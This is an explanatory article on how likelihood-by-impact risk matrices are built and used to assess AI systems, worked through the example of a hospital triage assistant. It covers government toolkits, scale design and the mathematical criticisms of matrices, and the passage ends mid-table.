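# Likelihood-by-impact risk matrices for AI systems and expert override of safety-critical ratings

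## What a risk matrix is and who uses one for AI

A risk matrix is a grid for rating a possible harm. Someone judges how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, finds the row for that likelihood and the column for that severity, and reads a rating such as low, medium or high where the two meet. Safety engineers have used these grids for decades. Governments and companies now use them to decide how much scrutiny an AI system gets before people rely on it. Whoever writes the rules for a grid also has to decide whether an expert may override its rating when lives are at stake.

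### Rating one harm

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI assistant in its emergency department. Arriving patients describe their symptoms on a tablet, and the assistant classifies each patient as urgent or routine. The hospital uses an existing risk matrix to assess the assistant.

The hospital's team begins by naming a specific harm. "The AI makes mistakes" is too vague to rate because it covers everything from a misspelt name to a death. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, the risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2017) recommends writing down the event, its source, who or what could be harmed, and the consequence. The team might write that, during the first year of use, the assistant marks a patient who is having a heart attack as routine, and the patient dies in the waiting room.

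Next the team rates the likelihood, or how probable that harm is over a stated period or number of uses. The period matters because a death with a one-in-ten chance of happening during the year may have only a one-in-200,000 chance for any single patient. The team considers the whole year and settles on "unlikely". Then it rates the impact (many documents call this severity or consequence), which is how bad the harm would be if it happened. A death goes in the top category, "severe".

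For the last step the team needs the grid. This one comes from the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, which the agency wrote for government bodies:

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
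| Likely | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Almost certain | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |

"Unlikely" and "severe" meet at High. That category is the risk level.

A risk level has no effect until somebody attaches a consequence to it. The hospital might decide that the project lead can approve a Low risk, that a Medium risk needs extra safeguards and the medical director's signature, and that the assistant sees no patients while any risk is rated High. British government departments base the consequence on their "risk appetite", the amount of risk an organisation has decided to accept. Under the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a team compares each rated risk with that appetite and then chooses to avoid the risk (for the hospital, by not using the assistant), limit it, transfer it to a third party better placed to manage it, or accept it. The guidance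 describes setting the appetite as the hardest part and recommends that a department's board sign it off.

Teams often rate the same risk twice. Inherent risk is the level before they add new safeguards, and residual risk is the level that remains afterwards. The hospital could have a nurse check every "routine" verdict within ten minutes. If the team judges that this lowers the likelihood of the death from "unlikely" to "rare", an inherent High becomes a residual Medium, and the project needs a signature instead of facing a halt.

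Definitions of "inherent risk" also differ. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* takes into account the baseline controls an organisation already has, while Talbot uses the term for the level of risk with no controls at all. If nurses already look over every arrival, only the Australian definition counts this as a control, so the same assistant can start from two different risk levels.

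### Words, scores and measured quantities

The categories along each side of the grid form an ordinal scale, which has an order but no fixed distance between its steps. For example, "severe" is worse than "major", but the scale doesn't specify how much worse.

An assessment that uses only words, like the hospital's, is qualitative, while a semi-quantitative assessment assigns numbers to the categories. In the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, so a harm with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5 gets a risk score of 10. Even Talbot, who defends matrices, warns that these numbers have no mathematical meaning beyond relative rank. Several of the mathematical faults that critics find in matrices come from treating the numbers as measurements.

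A quantitative assessment calculates risk from actual quantities. Suppose 20,000 patients a year use the assistant and 1 in 100 of them, or 200, has an emergency where minutes matter. If the assistant marks 1 in 50 of those emergencies as routine, it misses four a year. If 1 in 40 of the patients it misses dies because of the delay, the hospital should expect 4 ÷ 40 = 0.1 deaths a year, or about one every ten years.

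A fuller analysis would give a probability for each possible outcome, called a probability distribution. If the deaths occur independently and at a steady rate, the hospital has roughly a 90% chance of no deaths in a year, a 9% chance of exactly one and a 0.5% chance of more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes such distributions as the basis for quantitative measures of risk.

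The team can also use this arithmetic to estimate how much the nurse's check helps. If the check catches three misses in four, expected deaths fall from 0.1 to 0.025 a year, and the team can weigh that reduction against the cost of the nurse's time. On the grid, the same improvement moves the harm by one row or not at all. But every number in the calculation needs evidence, and a hospital that has never run the assistant has very little.

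### From military safety to AI governance

The US Department of Defense did much to establish the risk matrix. It took an early step towards the modern grid in January 1978, when it revised its instruction on occupational safety. By March 1984, its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882B, contained a matrix with five likelihood levels and four severity categories. Safety staff in aviation, offshore operations, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity also built versions. They could often count past failures when rating familiar equipment, which people rating a new AI system usually cannot do.

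Ziosi and colleagues contrast two definitions of risk in international standards. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard, defines risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it more narrowly as a combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. IEC 31010, a catalogue of assessment techniques, includes the risk matrix as one option among many, under the name "consequence–likelihood matrix". ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on adapting the general risk-management process to AI, though its drafters largely had narrow, single-purpose systems in mind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) also treats risk as a combination of probability and consequence, but does not prescribe a particular matrix.

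Article 3 of the EU AI Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not require anyone to use a matrix. Matrices are mentioned by name in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. The chapter includes an example of a qualitative matrix entry, "probability: unlikely" paired with "impact: high", and of a quantitative one, a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

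Such an estimate does not necessarily determine whether a model is released. The European Commission has signatories sort risks into tiers defined by what a model can do, but including risk estimates in those definitions is optional, so the tiers can rest entirely on capability tests. Signatories must still take their risk analysis into account and leave a safety margin, and they may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Requiring them to estimate harm goes beyond earlier company practice, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, because developers typically only compared test results with capability thresholds.

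The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that some developers include basic risk matrices in their frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which a company explains how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models. Of the twelve developers whose risk tiers the report lists, only Cohere labels its tiers by likelihood and severity of harm, from low to very high. Several others set theirs by capability. The report adds that frontier safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power.

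They cite NVIDIA's framework as their example of a matrix, but it fits the description loosely. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes two procedures. The first rates each product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the product's level. The level does not depend on likelihood. The hospital's assistant would get at least a 3, because healthcare is a level-3 use, and a 5 if it acted as an autonomous agent without user approval. At level 3, engineers document their safeguards and test results for periodic review. At level 4 a business unit leader must approve the risk assessment, and at level 5 an independent committee must.

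NVIDIA's second procedure is closer to a matrix, with a third factor added. Engineers score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and a figure for how hard it is to detect and predict. In Simkin and colleagues' example, a disinformation hazard starts at 49 and drops to 5 once engineers block toxic prompts, limit the rate of requests and watermark the output. No combination of the scores in NVIDIA's own table multiplies to 49 (the nearest is 48), so the example is best taken as a template for the paperwork, not as evidence that those three safeguards cut the risk by nine-tenths.

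Governments use risk matrices more literally. The Australian tool is for public-sector teams planning a particular use of AI. Assessors rate likelihood and consequence separately for each category of risk. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI impact assessment tool*, 21 volunteer agencies tried an earlier draft between September and November 2024. The agency has since issued guidance to go with the tool's twelve sections (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). The British guidance, from September 2026, is for anyone who designs, buys or runs AI products in government. Teams score from 1 to 5 in nine categories, including finance, legal compliance, security and physical safety, so a threat to a patient's life goes into the same workbook, on the same scales, as a budget overrun.

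### The case for using one

The most obvious advantage of a risk matrix is speed, because a group can rate a few dozen risks in an afternoon workshop. Talbot argues that the exercise steers managers towards the risks that most need attention and lets them see all the risks at a glance. He says it hardly matters for that purpose whether a risk ranks third or fourth.

A matrix also works when data are scarce, which for AI is most of the time. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* notes the lack of historical data and has teams estimate likelihood from expert judgement, model test results, early trials and any service records. The hospital can't calculate expected deaths if nobody knows how often the assistant misses a heart attack, but five clinicians can still debate whether to rate a death "rare" or "unlikely".

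Arguing over a rating may be more useful than the rating itself. Talbot gives the hypothetical case of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. The assessors first rate a minor injury from a fall as "unlikely". They then find more than seven such falls in ten years of incident reports and change the rating to "possible". They also realise that an injury would bring questions from an internal committee, so they raise the consequence rating too. The overall level moves only from Very Low to Low, but the assessors have learned something new about their kitchen.

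Filling in a risk matrix also leaves a record, so when something goes wrong or an official moves on, a colleague can look up what the team believed and why. In the pilot version of the Australian tool, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, assessors explained each rating in 200 words or fewer. British teams log each risk with its scores and treatment, and the Government Digital Service encourages departments to share their logs with it.

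Talbot argues for risk matrices from professional experience, without a trial comparing teams that use a matrix with teams that do not, and he promotes his own risk-assessment software in the same article. He replies to critics that any tool will sometimes give unequal risks the same rating, which is true but does not show how often a matrix does so. He also says that independent teams will reach similar ratings if the risk and the scales are well defined, but otherwise probably will not. Ziosi and colleagues caution that scores in particular can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Because a matrix requires little data, a team may also lack the evidence to notice that a rating is wrong.

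Does the hospital's High rating track the size of the risk? On the Australian grid, an almost certain death and an unlikely one are both High. Would another team give the same assistant the same rating from the same evidence? Writing "rare" where the first team wrote "unlikely" would be enough to lower the rating to Medium.

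## Writing the likelihood and impact scales

Two teams that agree about how an AI system behaves can still rate the same risk differently, one as "rare" and the other as "unlikely". One team may be estimating the chance per patient and the other the chance per year, or one may be rating the chance of a missed heart attack and the other the chance of a death. An organisation can prevent much of this disagreement by defining what assessors should rate and the numbers for each category before they start.

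### Defining the harm

The hospital expects about four missed emergencies and 0.1 deaths a year. The chance of at least one event in a year is about 98% if the team rates "the assistant marks an emergency as routine", and just under 10% if it rates "a patient dies after the assistant marks an emergency as routine". Either event is worth rating, as long as the team pairs its likelihood with the impact of that same event. A team that combines the 98% from the first event with the death from the second would rate a death as nearly certain every year, when the hospital expects about one every ten years.

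A likelihood rating depends on the number of uses it covers as well as on the event. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error once in every 100,000 uses. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. The last column of the table below shows the matching likelihood categories from the British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*.

| Uses counted | Expected errors | Chance of at least one | Category |
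|---|---|---|---|
| One use | 0.00001 | 0.001% | Rare |
| 20,000 (one year at the hospital) | 0.2 | 18% | Unlikely |
| 100,000 (five years at the hospital) | 1 | 63% | Likely |
| 1 million (one day on a large public service) | 10 | Over 99.99% | Almost certain |

The error rate is the same in every row. The large service would make about 3,650 errors a year, yet on a yearly scale it would share the top category with a service that made ten. For errors this common, the expected number per year is more informative than the chance of at least one. A thousand people who ask a chatbot the same question can all get the same wrong answer, so errors may also cluster, and an annual average then gives little idea of how many could occur on the worst day.

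The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of the government's classified assessment of national emergencies, defines likelihood as the chance that a scenario happens at least once in five years, or in two years if somebody would have to cause it deliberately (Cabinet Office, *Risk assessment methodology*). Malicious threats change faster, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). But both kinds of risk go on the same grid. At a steady rate, a 20% chance over two years is about 10.6% a year, while a 20% chance over five years is about 4.4% a year. A cyber attack can therefore be more than twice as frequent as a storm in the same row.

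Assessors also need to know whose harm to count. The hospital could count only patients the assistant wrongly marks as routine, or also those who wait longer because it marks too many others as urgent. Averages can hide a badly served group. A miss rate of 1 in 50 could mean 1 in 100 for eight-ninths of patients and 1 in 10 for the remaining ninth, who might be the patients who struggle to describe their symptoms in English. Analysts for the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) handle this by giving some threats a separate rating for how unequally they would affect groups such as prisoners, people in social care and the most deprived fifth of the population.

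The remaining choice is whether to rate a typical case or a bad one. In a typical miss, a nurse notices an hour later and the patient recovers, while in a bad one the patient dies. In a worse case, a faulty software update makes the assistant miss every emergency for three months, and two patients die. British officials ask for a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for every national risk. Otherwise, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they could compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

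People can still disagree about what counts as "reasonable". The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes the worst plausible version of each risk after discounting "highly unlikely" variations, yet its lowest likelihood band is for scenarios with less than a 0.2% chance. "Highly unlikely" presumably means unlikely given that some version of the event happens, but the register sets no cut-off. If assessors use only one scenario, it may also be the wrong one. Until 2023 the register based its pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, and since Covid-19 the government has moved towards using several varied scenarios to assess a risk's impacts. A hospital could likewise rate the single death and the faulty update as two separate risks.

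### The British toolkit's scales

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has this likelihood scale:

| Score | Category | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | Under 5% |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5–20% |
| 3 | Possible | 20–50% |
| 4 | Likely | 50–80% |
| 5 | Almost certain | Over 80% |

Its impact scale covers effects on the business, staff, service users and reputation. These are the main measures with numbers:

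| Score | Financial loss | Downtime | Staff turnover | Delay for service users | Cost to citizens | Rise in complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour | Under 1% | Under 1 hour | Under £1,000 | Under 1% |
| 2 Minor | £10,000–£50,000 | 1–4 hours | 1–2% | 1–4 hours | £1,000–£5,000 | 1–2% |
| 3 Moderate | £50,000–£200,000 | 4–8 hours | 2–4% | 4–8 hours | £5,000–£20,000 | 2–4% |
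| 4 Major | £200,000–£1 million | 8–24 hours | 4–8% | 8–24 hours | £20,000–£100,000 | 4–8% |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours | Over 8% | Over 24 hours | Over £100,000 | Over 8% |

Absenteeism has the same percentage bands as turnover, and staff training costs have the same bands as costs to citizens. The table uses graded phrases for effects that are hard to count. For public trust, these range from "no change" to a "slight", "noticeable", "significant" or "severe" decrease.

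The guidance does not give a time period for its probabilities. It calls for managing risk from the first idea for a system until its retirement, so one team might rate a three-month trial and another a ten-year service life. If a harm has a 4% chance each year, the first team would call it "rare", but the second would call it "possible" because the chance over ten years is about 34%.

The lowest band is also very wide. Harms with a 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance are both "rare", though the first is 40,000 times as likely. This matters most for safety-critical risks (those that could end in death, serious injury or other severe, irreversible harm), because people expect such outcomes to be far less common than 1 in 20. With the nurse's check, the hospital's yearly chance of a death is already about 2.5%, so the likelihood score would stay at 1 even if the hospital made the assistant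 a hundred times safer.

At the other end, the top impact band has no upper limit. Losses of £1.1 million and £1 billion both score 5. So does a 25-hour outage of any AI tool, whether it sorts emergency patients or suggests titles for meeting notes. Some government systems make decisions about millions of people, and for these the scale cannot distinguish a temporary setback from a national scandal, though a department may sensibly reserve its top score for the worst thing that could happen to one project.

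The most serious gap is that the impact table has no level for injury or death. The toolkit has departments set an appetite for "risks to people and the environment", a category that includes effects on physical and mental well-being, but the nearest entries in the impact table are absenteeism, morale and delays. If a patient dies after 50 minutes in the waiting room, the table directly measures only the delay, which scores 1 because it is under an hour.

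Few teams would score a death as a 1. Under the guidance, they should consult experts and stakeholders about impacts they can't quantify, and the general label for a 5 is "catastrophic." But teams would have to decide for themselves what counts as catastrophic, and they might disagree about a broken hip or a suicide attempt.

It is also unclear whose losses to add up. If an AI system overcharges 10,000 people by £15 each, the total cost to citizens is £150,000, which counts as catastrophic, while the cost to each citizen is negligible. If the department absorbs the same £150,000, the loss is moderate. When a failure could have several outcomes, the toolkit lets teams either weight the outcomes or use the highest score, so it is unclear whether a team is rating the typical case or the worst one. For example, if a missed emergency scores 2 when the patient recovers and 5 when the patient dies,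 weighting by how often each happens gives 2.1, and taking the highest gives 5.

The guidance describes the toolkit as a starting point and the likelihood table as an example of a standardised scale. Departments can therefore write a better scale, but those short of time will probably use the example.

### Bands that grow by a constant factor

The National Risk Register covers much rarer events. Each likelihood band starts at five times the probability of the one before, and the example bands for deaths grow by about the same factor:

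| Score | Chance in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Three of the register's five likelihood bands fall within the AI toolkit's "rare" band. The toolkit's "catastrophic" rating for financial loss starts at about the same amount of money as the register's lowest impact score.

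When band boundaries grow by a constant factor, moving up one band always means the same proportional change, and two risks in the same closed band can differ by at most that factor. The toolkit's likelihood boundaries of 5%, 20%, 50% and 80% grow by factors of 4, then 2.5, then 1.6. Moving from "rare" to "unlikely" can therefore reflect a much larger proportional change in risk than moving from "possible" to "likely". The toolkit's money bands grow fairly steadily, by a factor of 4 or 5, but its staff turnover bands only double, so one extra point represents a larger proportional increase for money than for turnover.

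Five bands have four boundaries, so a factor of 5 between adjacent boundaries spans a 125-fold range (from 0.2% to 25% in the register), and a factor of 10 spans a 1,000-fold range. A larger factor covers rarer events but groups together risks that differ more, while a smaller one requires assessors to make finer distinctions than their evidence may support. Adding a sixth or seventh band is often the easiest way to widen the range without increasing the factor.

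The open bands at each end also need attention. UKHSA uses the same fivefold likelihood steps, but its lowest band for deaths is 0 to 40, so an outbreak that kills nobody and one that kills 40 people score the same on that measure. Its scale for deaths also starts at a different point from the national register's, so an event with 3,000 deaths scores 5 in the register and 4 in UKHSA's assessment. UKHSA acknowledges that its overall impact scores differ slightly from the register's for the same scenario.

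Putting deaths and money in the same row also creates an exchange rate between them, even if nobody intended one. The register's lowest band starts at one death or £1 million of economic cost. Its highest band starts at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which is £10 million per death. The rate rises because the money bands grow tenfold at each step and the death bands fivefold.

When the labels are plain numbers from 1 to 5, readers can also miss that each step up the scale multiplies the likelihood or impact. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants. In the first, 1,426 people, recruited to match the UK population by age and sex, saw two hypothetical flood risks on one of three matrix designs or in a paragraph of text, then answered questions comparing the risks. The second experiment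 added labels that grow with the scale (1, 5, 25, 125 and 625), which helped people understand the matrix. Making the boxes larger towards the high-risk corner helped less, and a matrix was not always better than text.

The participants were members of the public comparing floods, so the effect could be smaller among people who rate AI systems professionally. Experts can also misread scales, though. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic (equal distances represent equal multiples).

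### Describing harm in words

*Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, gives assessors a short description instead of a number for each of five consequence levels across eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, stereotyping, privacy and harm to people or the environment. Descriptions suit harms that are hard to count. For example, an assessor can recognise "noticeable public discomfort and criticism" of a stereotyping chatbot without quantifying it.

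The descriptions work less well for a death. None of the eight sets mentions death or physical injury. The "severe" level for harm to people is "widespread, profound harm and severe distress affecting broad segments of the public". One patient's death in a waiting room is a profound harm but not a widespread one, so an assessor could reasonably choose the level below, "major", which covers "significant public harm causing distress and potentially lasting damage". On the Australian grid, that choice would lower the hospital's rating from High to Medium.

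The Digital Transformation Agency's earlier pilot version, *Risk consequence rating advice*, came closer. It included a ninth category of risk, for AI that influences decisions, and the severe level in that category included "potentially endangering lives". The agency left that category out of the 2025 guidance. It does instruct assessors to choose the higher rating if they are uncertain or disagree, so the death would be rated severe if someone questioned the "major" rating, but an assessor who felt sure that "major" was correct would have no reason to question it.

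Several descriptions also mix the harm with the reaction to it. A severe reputational risk is one where a minister "expresses loss of confidence or trust in agency", and many of the milder levels assume that somebody fixes the problem quickly. An assessor who expects a fast response may then rate the consequence of the same failure lower, and can easily count one safeguard twice, in both the likelihood and the consequence ratings.

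### What people mean by "unlikely"

Government documents do not agree on what likelihood words mean:

| Source | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|
| *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | 5–20% |
| Australian pilot | 5–30% |
| UK intelligence analysts' scale, in the 2025 register | 25–35% |

The two British ranges don't overlap. An official who moves from national security to an AI project would have to call a 10% risk "unlikely" instead of "highly unlikely". The Australian pilot's probabilities are ambiguous because they refer to "the foreseeable future", which could be a budget year or a decade.

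The same probability band can get opposite labels. On the intelligence analysts' scale, a 5–25% chance is "highly unlikely". The UK government's 2026 guide puts a future pandemic in the same band but calls its likelihood "High", which it is compared with the other emergencies in the register. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from a professional body for business continuity, reported this rating as "a high likelihood of occurring", which many readers would take to mean more likely than not.

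Experiments show that readers stray from the official definitions of probability terms. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked members of the public in 24 countries to interpret sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel defines "very unlikely", for example, as a chance of less than 10%. Across 17 languages, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, but they came nearer to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the term.

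Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways to show readers the numerical range behind a probability term. They randomly assigned 924 people to groups that read statements containing terms from a US intelligence standard. One group saw the official range in brackets after each term, another could click to open a table, a third could hover over the term to see the range, and a fourth got no numbers. People's interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time with the brackets and 32% of the time with no numbers, while the table and hover text made no substantial difference.

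Although these participants were reading likelihood words rather than choosing them, the same confusion would affect someone filling in a matrix. If an assessor thinks of "unlikely" as about 30%, a 10% risk will seem to belong in "rare". The obvious remedy is to print the range beside each word on the rating form and have assessors write down a probability before they choose a category.

### A scale for the hospital's assistant

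The hospital could start its form by fully defining the event it is rating: *During one year of use on about 20,000 emergency patients at this hospital, the assistant marks a patient with a life-threatening condition as routine, and the delay causes the stated harm.* The team would fill in one line for each harm, including the worst plausible one, and record the miss rate separately for any group with enough test cases.

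For likelihood, expected events per year work better than percentages because they do not bunch up at 100%. These bands grow fivefold, and a value on a boundary goes in the higher band:

| Level | Expected events a year | Equivalent rate per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.002 | Under 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 0.002–0.01 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 2 million |
| 3 | 0.01–0.05 | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 400,000 |
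| 4 | 0.05–0.25 | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 80,000 |
| 5 | 0.25–1.25 | 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| 6 | Over 1.25 | Over 1 in 16,000 |

The impact scale needs to name injury and death:

| Level | Harm to patients |
|---|---|
| 1 | Delay or distress with no physical injury |
| 2 | Injury that needs extra treatment, followed by full recovery |
| 3 | Permanent injury |
| 4 | One death |
| 5 | Two or more deaths, with the estimated number written beside the rating |

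The first three impact levels are purely ordinal, since no agreed number of temporary injuries equals a permanent one. The top level still has no upper limit, but the written number distinguishes two deaths from twenty. The hospital can also roughly estimate how bad things could get. If the assistant missed all 200 emergencies in a year and one in 40 of those patients died, about five people would die.

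On this scale, the single death, with an expected frequency of 0.1 a year, scores 4 for both likelihood and impact. The nurse's check lowers the frequency to 0.025 and the likelihood score to 3. Reducing the frequency another hundredfold would lower the likelihood score to 1, but would not change the rating on the British toolkit's scale.

The team should also record how uncertain its likelihood estimate is. If the hospital tried the assistant on 150 past emergencies and it missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 in 50. UKHSA shows such uncertainty with arrows that extend across one or two neighbouring bands. If the hospital's evidence fits any miss rate from 1 in 250 to 1 in 25, expected deaths without the nurse's check range from 0.02 to 0.2 a year. The form should then show a likelihood of "3 to 4".

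If ten similar hospitals adopt the assistant and a health authority rates them together, the risk to each patient stays the same, but total expected deaths without the check rise from 0.1 to 1 a year. The likelihood rating therefore rises from 4 to 5, and the authority has to rewrite the first line of the form.

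## Turning two ratings into one risk level

For each harm, the hospital now has a likelihood and an impact, which it needs to combine into one risk level. British departments that follow the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* multiply the two category numbers. Australian agencies look up the two category names in a grid with a preset level for every combination. Both methods take a few seconds, but both can rank a small risk above a much larger one.

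### Multiplying and looking up

Multiplying the two ratings gives a score between 1 and 25. To turn that score into a risk level, somebody has to decide which scores are acceptable. The toolkit describes risk appetite in words, with five settings from "averse" to "eager". A department with a "cautious" appetite accepts a project only if there is "little chance" of a significant effect on anyone's well-being, the benefits outweigh the risk, and the team takes steps to reduce it. The department has to work out for itself whether a score of 8, for example, is low enough.

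The designers of a lookup grid choose the risk level for each pair of ratings, so they can give one rating more weight than the other. On the Digital Transformation Agency's grid, an unlikely but severe harm is High, while an almost certain but minor one is Medium. Multiplying the ratings would give both harms a score of 10 (2 × 5 and 5 × 2).

Some organisations both number and colour the cells. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army grid with five likelihood levels, four consequence levels, and weights of 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for consequence. He writes the formula as a product, but the numbers in the cells come from adding the weighted scores. In a product, the weights would multiply every cell by 0.24 and leave the order unchanged. An almost certain, negligible harm gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. A catastrophic harm that almost never happens gets 0.4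 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 and ranks higher. If the Army multiplied the unweighted category numbers instead, the negligible harm would score 5 and the catastrophic one 4. Wall found no stated reason for the weights.

### Why multiplying category numbers has no fixed meaning

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales to explain the problem with doing arithmetic on ordinal ratings. An ordinal scale supports only ranking. Adding and subtracting require an interval scale, such as temperature, where the steps are equal. Multiplying requires a ratio scale, such as weight, money or probability, where zero means none and 4 is twice 2. The ratings in a risk matrix, such as 2 for "unlikely" and 5 for "catastrophic", are only ordinal.

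One way to see the problem is to renumber the categories without changing their order. Krisper lists several numberings for the same five labels, including 1 to 5, 0 to 4, and a series that doubles at each step. These are the products for three harms:

| Harm | Numbered 1 to 5 | Numbered 0 to 4 | Numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely, moderate impact | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
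| Rare, catastrophic impact | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 1 × 16 = 16 |
| Almost certain, negligible impact | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 16 × 1 = 16 |

The moderate harm ranks highest under two of the numberings and lowest under the third, although the harms are the same and every numbering keeps "rare" below "unlikely" and "moderate" below "catastrophic". A team that numbers its scales from zero would give a rare catastrophe a score of 0.

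### Four losses on the British bands

Money makes it easy to check a score against the size of a risk, because an assessor can calculate the expected loss: the probability of the loss multiplied by its amount. This is roughly what a department would lose per project, on average, over many similar projects. The toolkit's bands give these scores:

| Risk | Expected loss | Likelihood × impact | Score |
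|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of losing £30,000 | £18,000 | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| 4% chance of losing £50 million | £2 million | 1 × 5 | 5 |
| 1% chance of losing £1.1 million | £11,000 | 1 × 5 | 5 |
| 4% chance of losing £1 billion | £40 million | 1 × 5 | 5 |

The £30,000 risk outranks the £50 million risk, although the £50 million risk has an expected loss about 111 times larger. This is called rank reversal. The last two risks get the same score, although one has an expected loss about 3,600 times the other's, which is called range compression.

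Even larger reversals are possible because no risk with a likelihood under 5% can score above 5, however much money is at stake. A 25% chance of losing £12,000 scores 3 × 2 = 6, so a department that handles its highest scores first would deal with that risk before a 4% chance of losing £1 billion.

A top likelihood band with no upper limit can cause the same problem. Krisper retells an example based on MIL-STD-882C, a later version of the US military's system safety standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The ounce counts as negligible damage and is rated Medium, while the 10 pounds counts as marginal or critical damage and is rated High. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. An AI system that makes a trivial error thousands of times a day could get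 too low a rating for the same reason.

### Cox's three rules for a grid

The best-known mathematical criticism comes from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who worked out in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) what a grid would have to look like to avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the argument step by step.

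Likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. Many different pairs have the same risk. For example, 0.2 × 0.8, 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.2 all equal 0.16. On the matrix, all the pairs with a risk of 0.16 form a curve that slopes downwards. The grid lines are straight, so the curve cuts through cells, and each of those cells contains some risks above 0.16 and some below. Pickering and Cowley (2010) point out in *Risk Matrices* that moving the lines or adding more doesn't prevent this. No grid can give every pair of equal risks the same rating, so Cox sets a weaker requirement.

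His minimum requirement is *weak consistency*, which means that every risk in a High cell must be larger than every risk in a Low cell. So a High cell can't share an edge with a Low cell. For example, suppose a Low cell covers impacts of 0.4 to 0.6, the High cell to its right covers 0.6 to 0.8, and both cover likelihoods of 0.6 to 0.8. The Low cell includes an impact of 0.59 with a likelihood of 0.79, which is a risk of 0.47. The High cell includes an impact of 0.61 with a likelihood of 0.61, which is a risk of only 0.37.

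Weak consistency also rules out High cells in the bottom row (lowest likelihood) and the left-hand column (lowest impact). Every cell in the bottom row includes likelihoods close to zero. Even at maximum impact, a likelihood of 0.001 gives a risk of at most 0.001, which is less than the 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 included in the Low corner cell. A grid therefore needs at least three levels, with Medium cells separating Low from High.

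*Betweenness* means that a small increase in both likelihood and impact should not take a risk straight from Low to High. Formally, any upward-sloping line from a Low cell to a High cell must pass through a cell rated neither Low nor High. No two-by-two grid can satisfy this.

Cox replaces the requirement that equal risks receive equal ratings with *consistent colouring*, which sets strict conditions only for High and Low ratings. A cell is High if it contains risks as large as those in other High cells and none as small as those in any Low cell. A cell is Low if it contains risks as small as those in other Low cells and none as large as those in any High cell. A cell may be Medium only if it lies between a Low and a High cell, or if its risks overlap with both groups.

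Cox proves that in any grid that follows all three rules, every cell in the left-hand column and the bottom row is Low, and no cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom is High. With three levels, a 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 grid can then have only one arrangement. This 5 × 5 grid, with evenly spaced lines, follows the rules too:

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
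|---|---|---|---|---|---|
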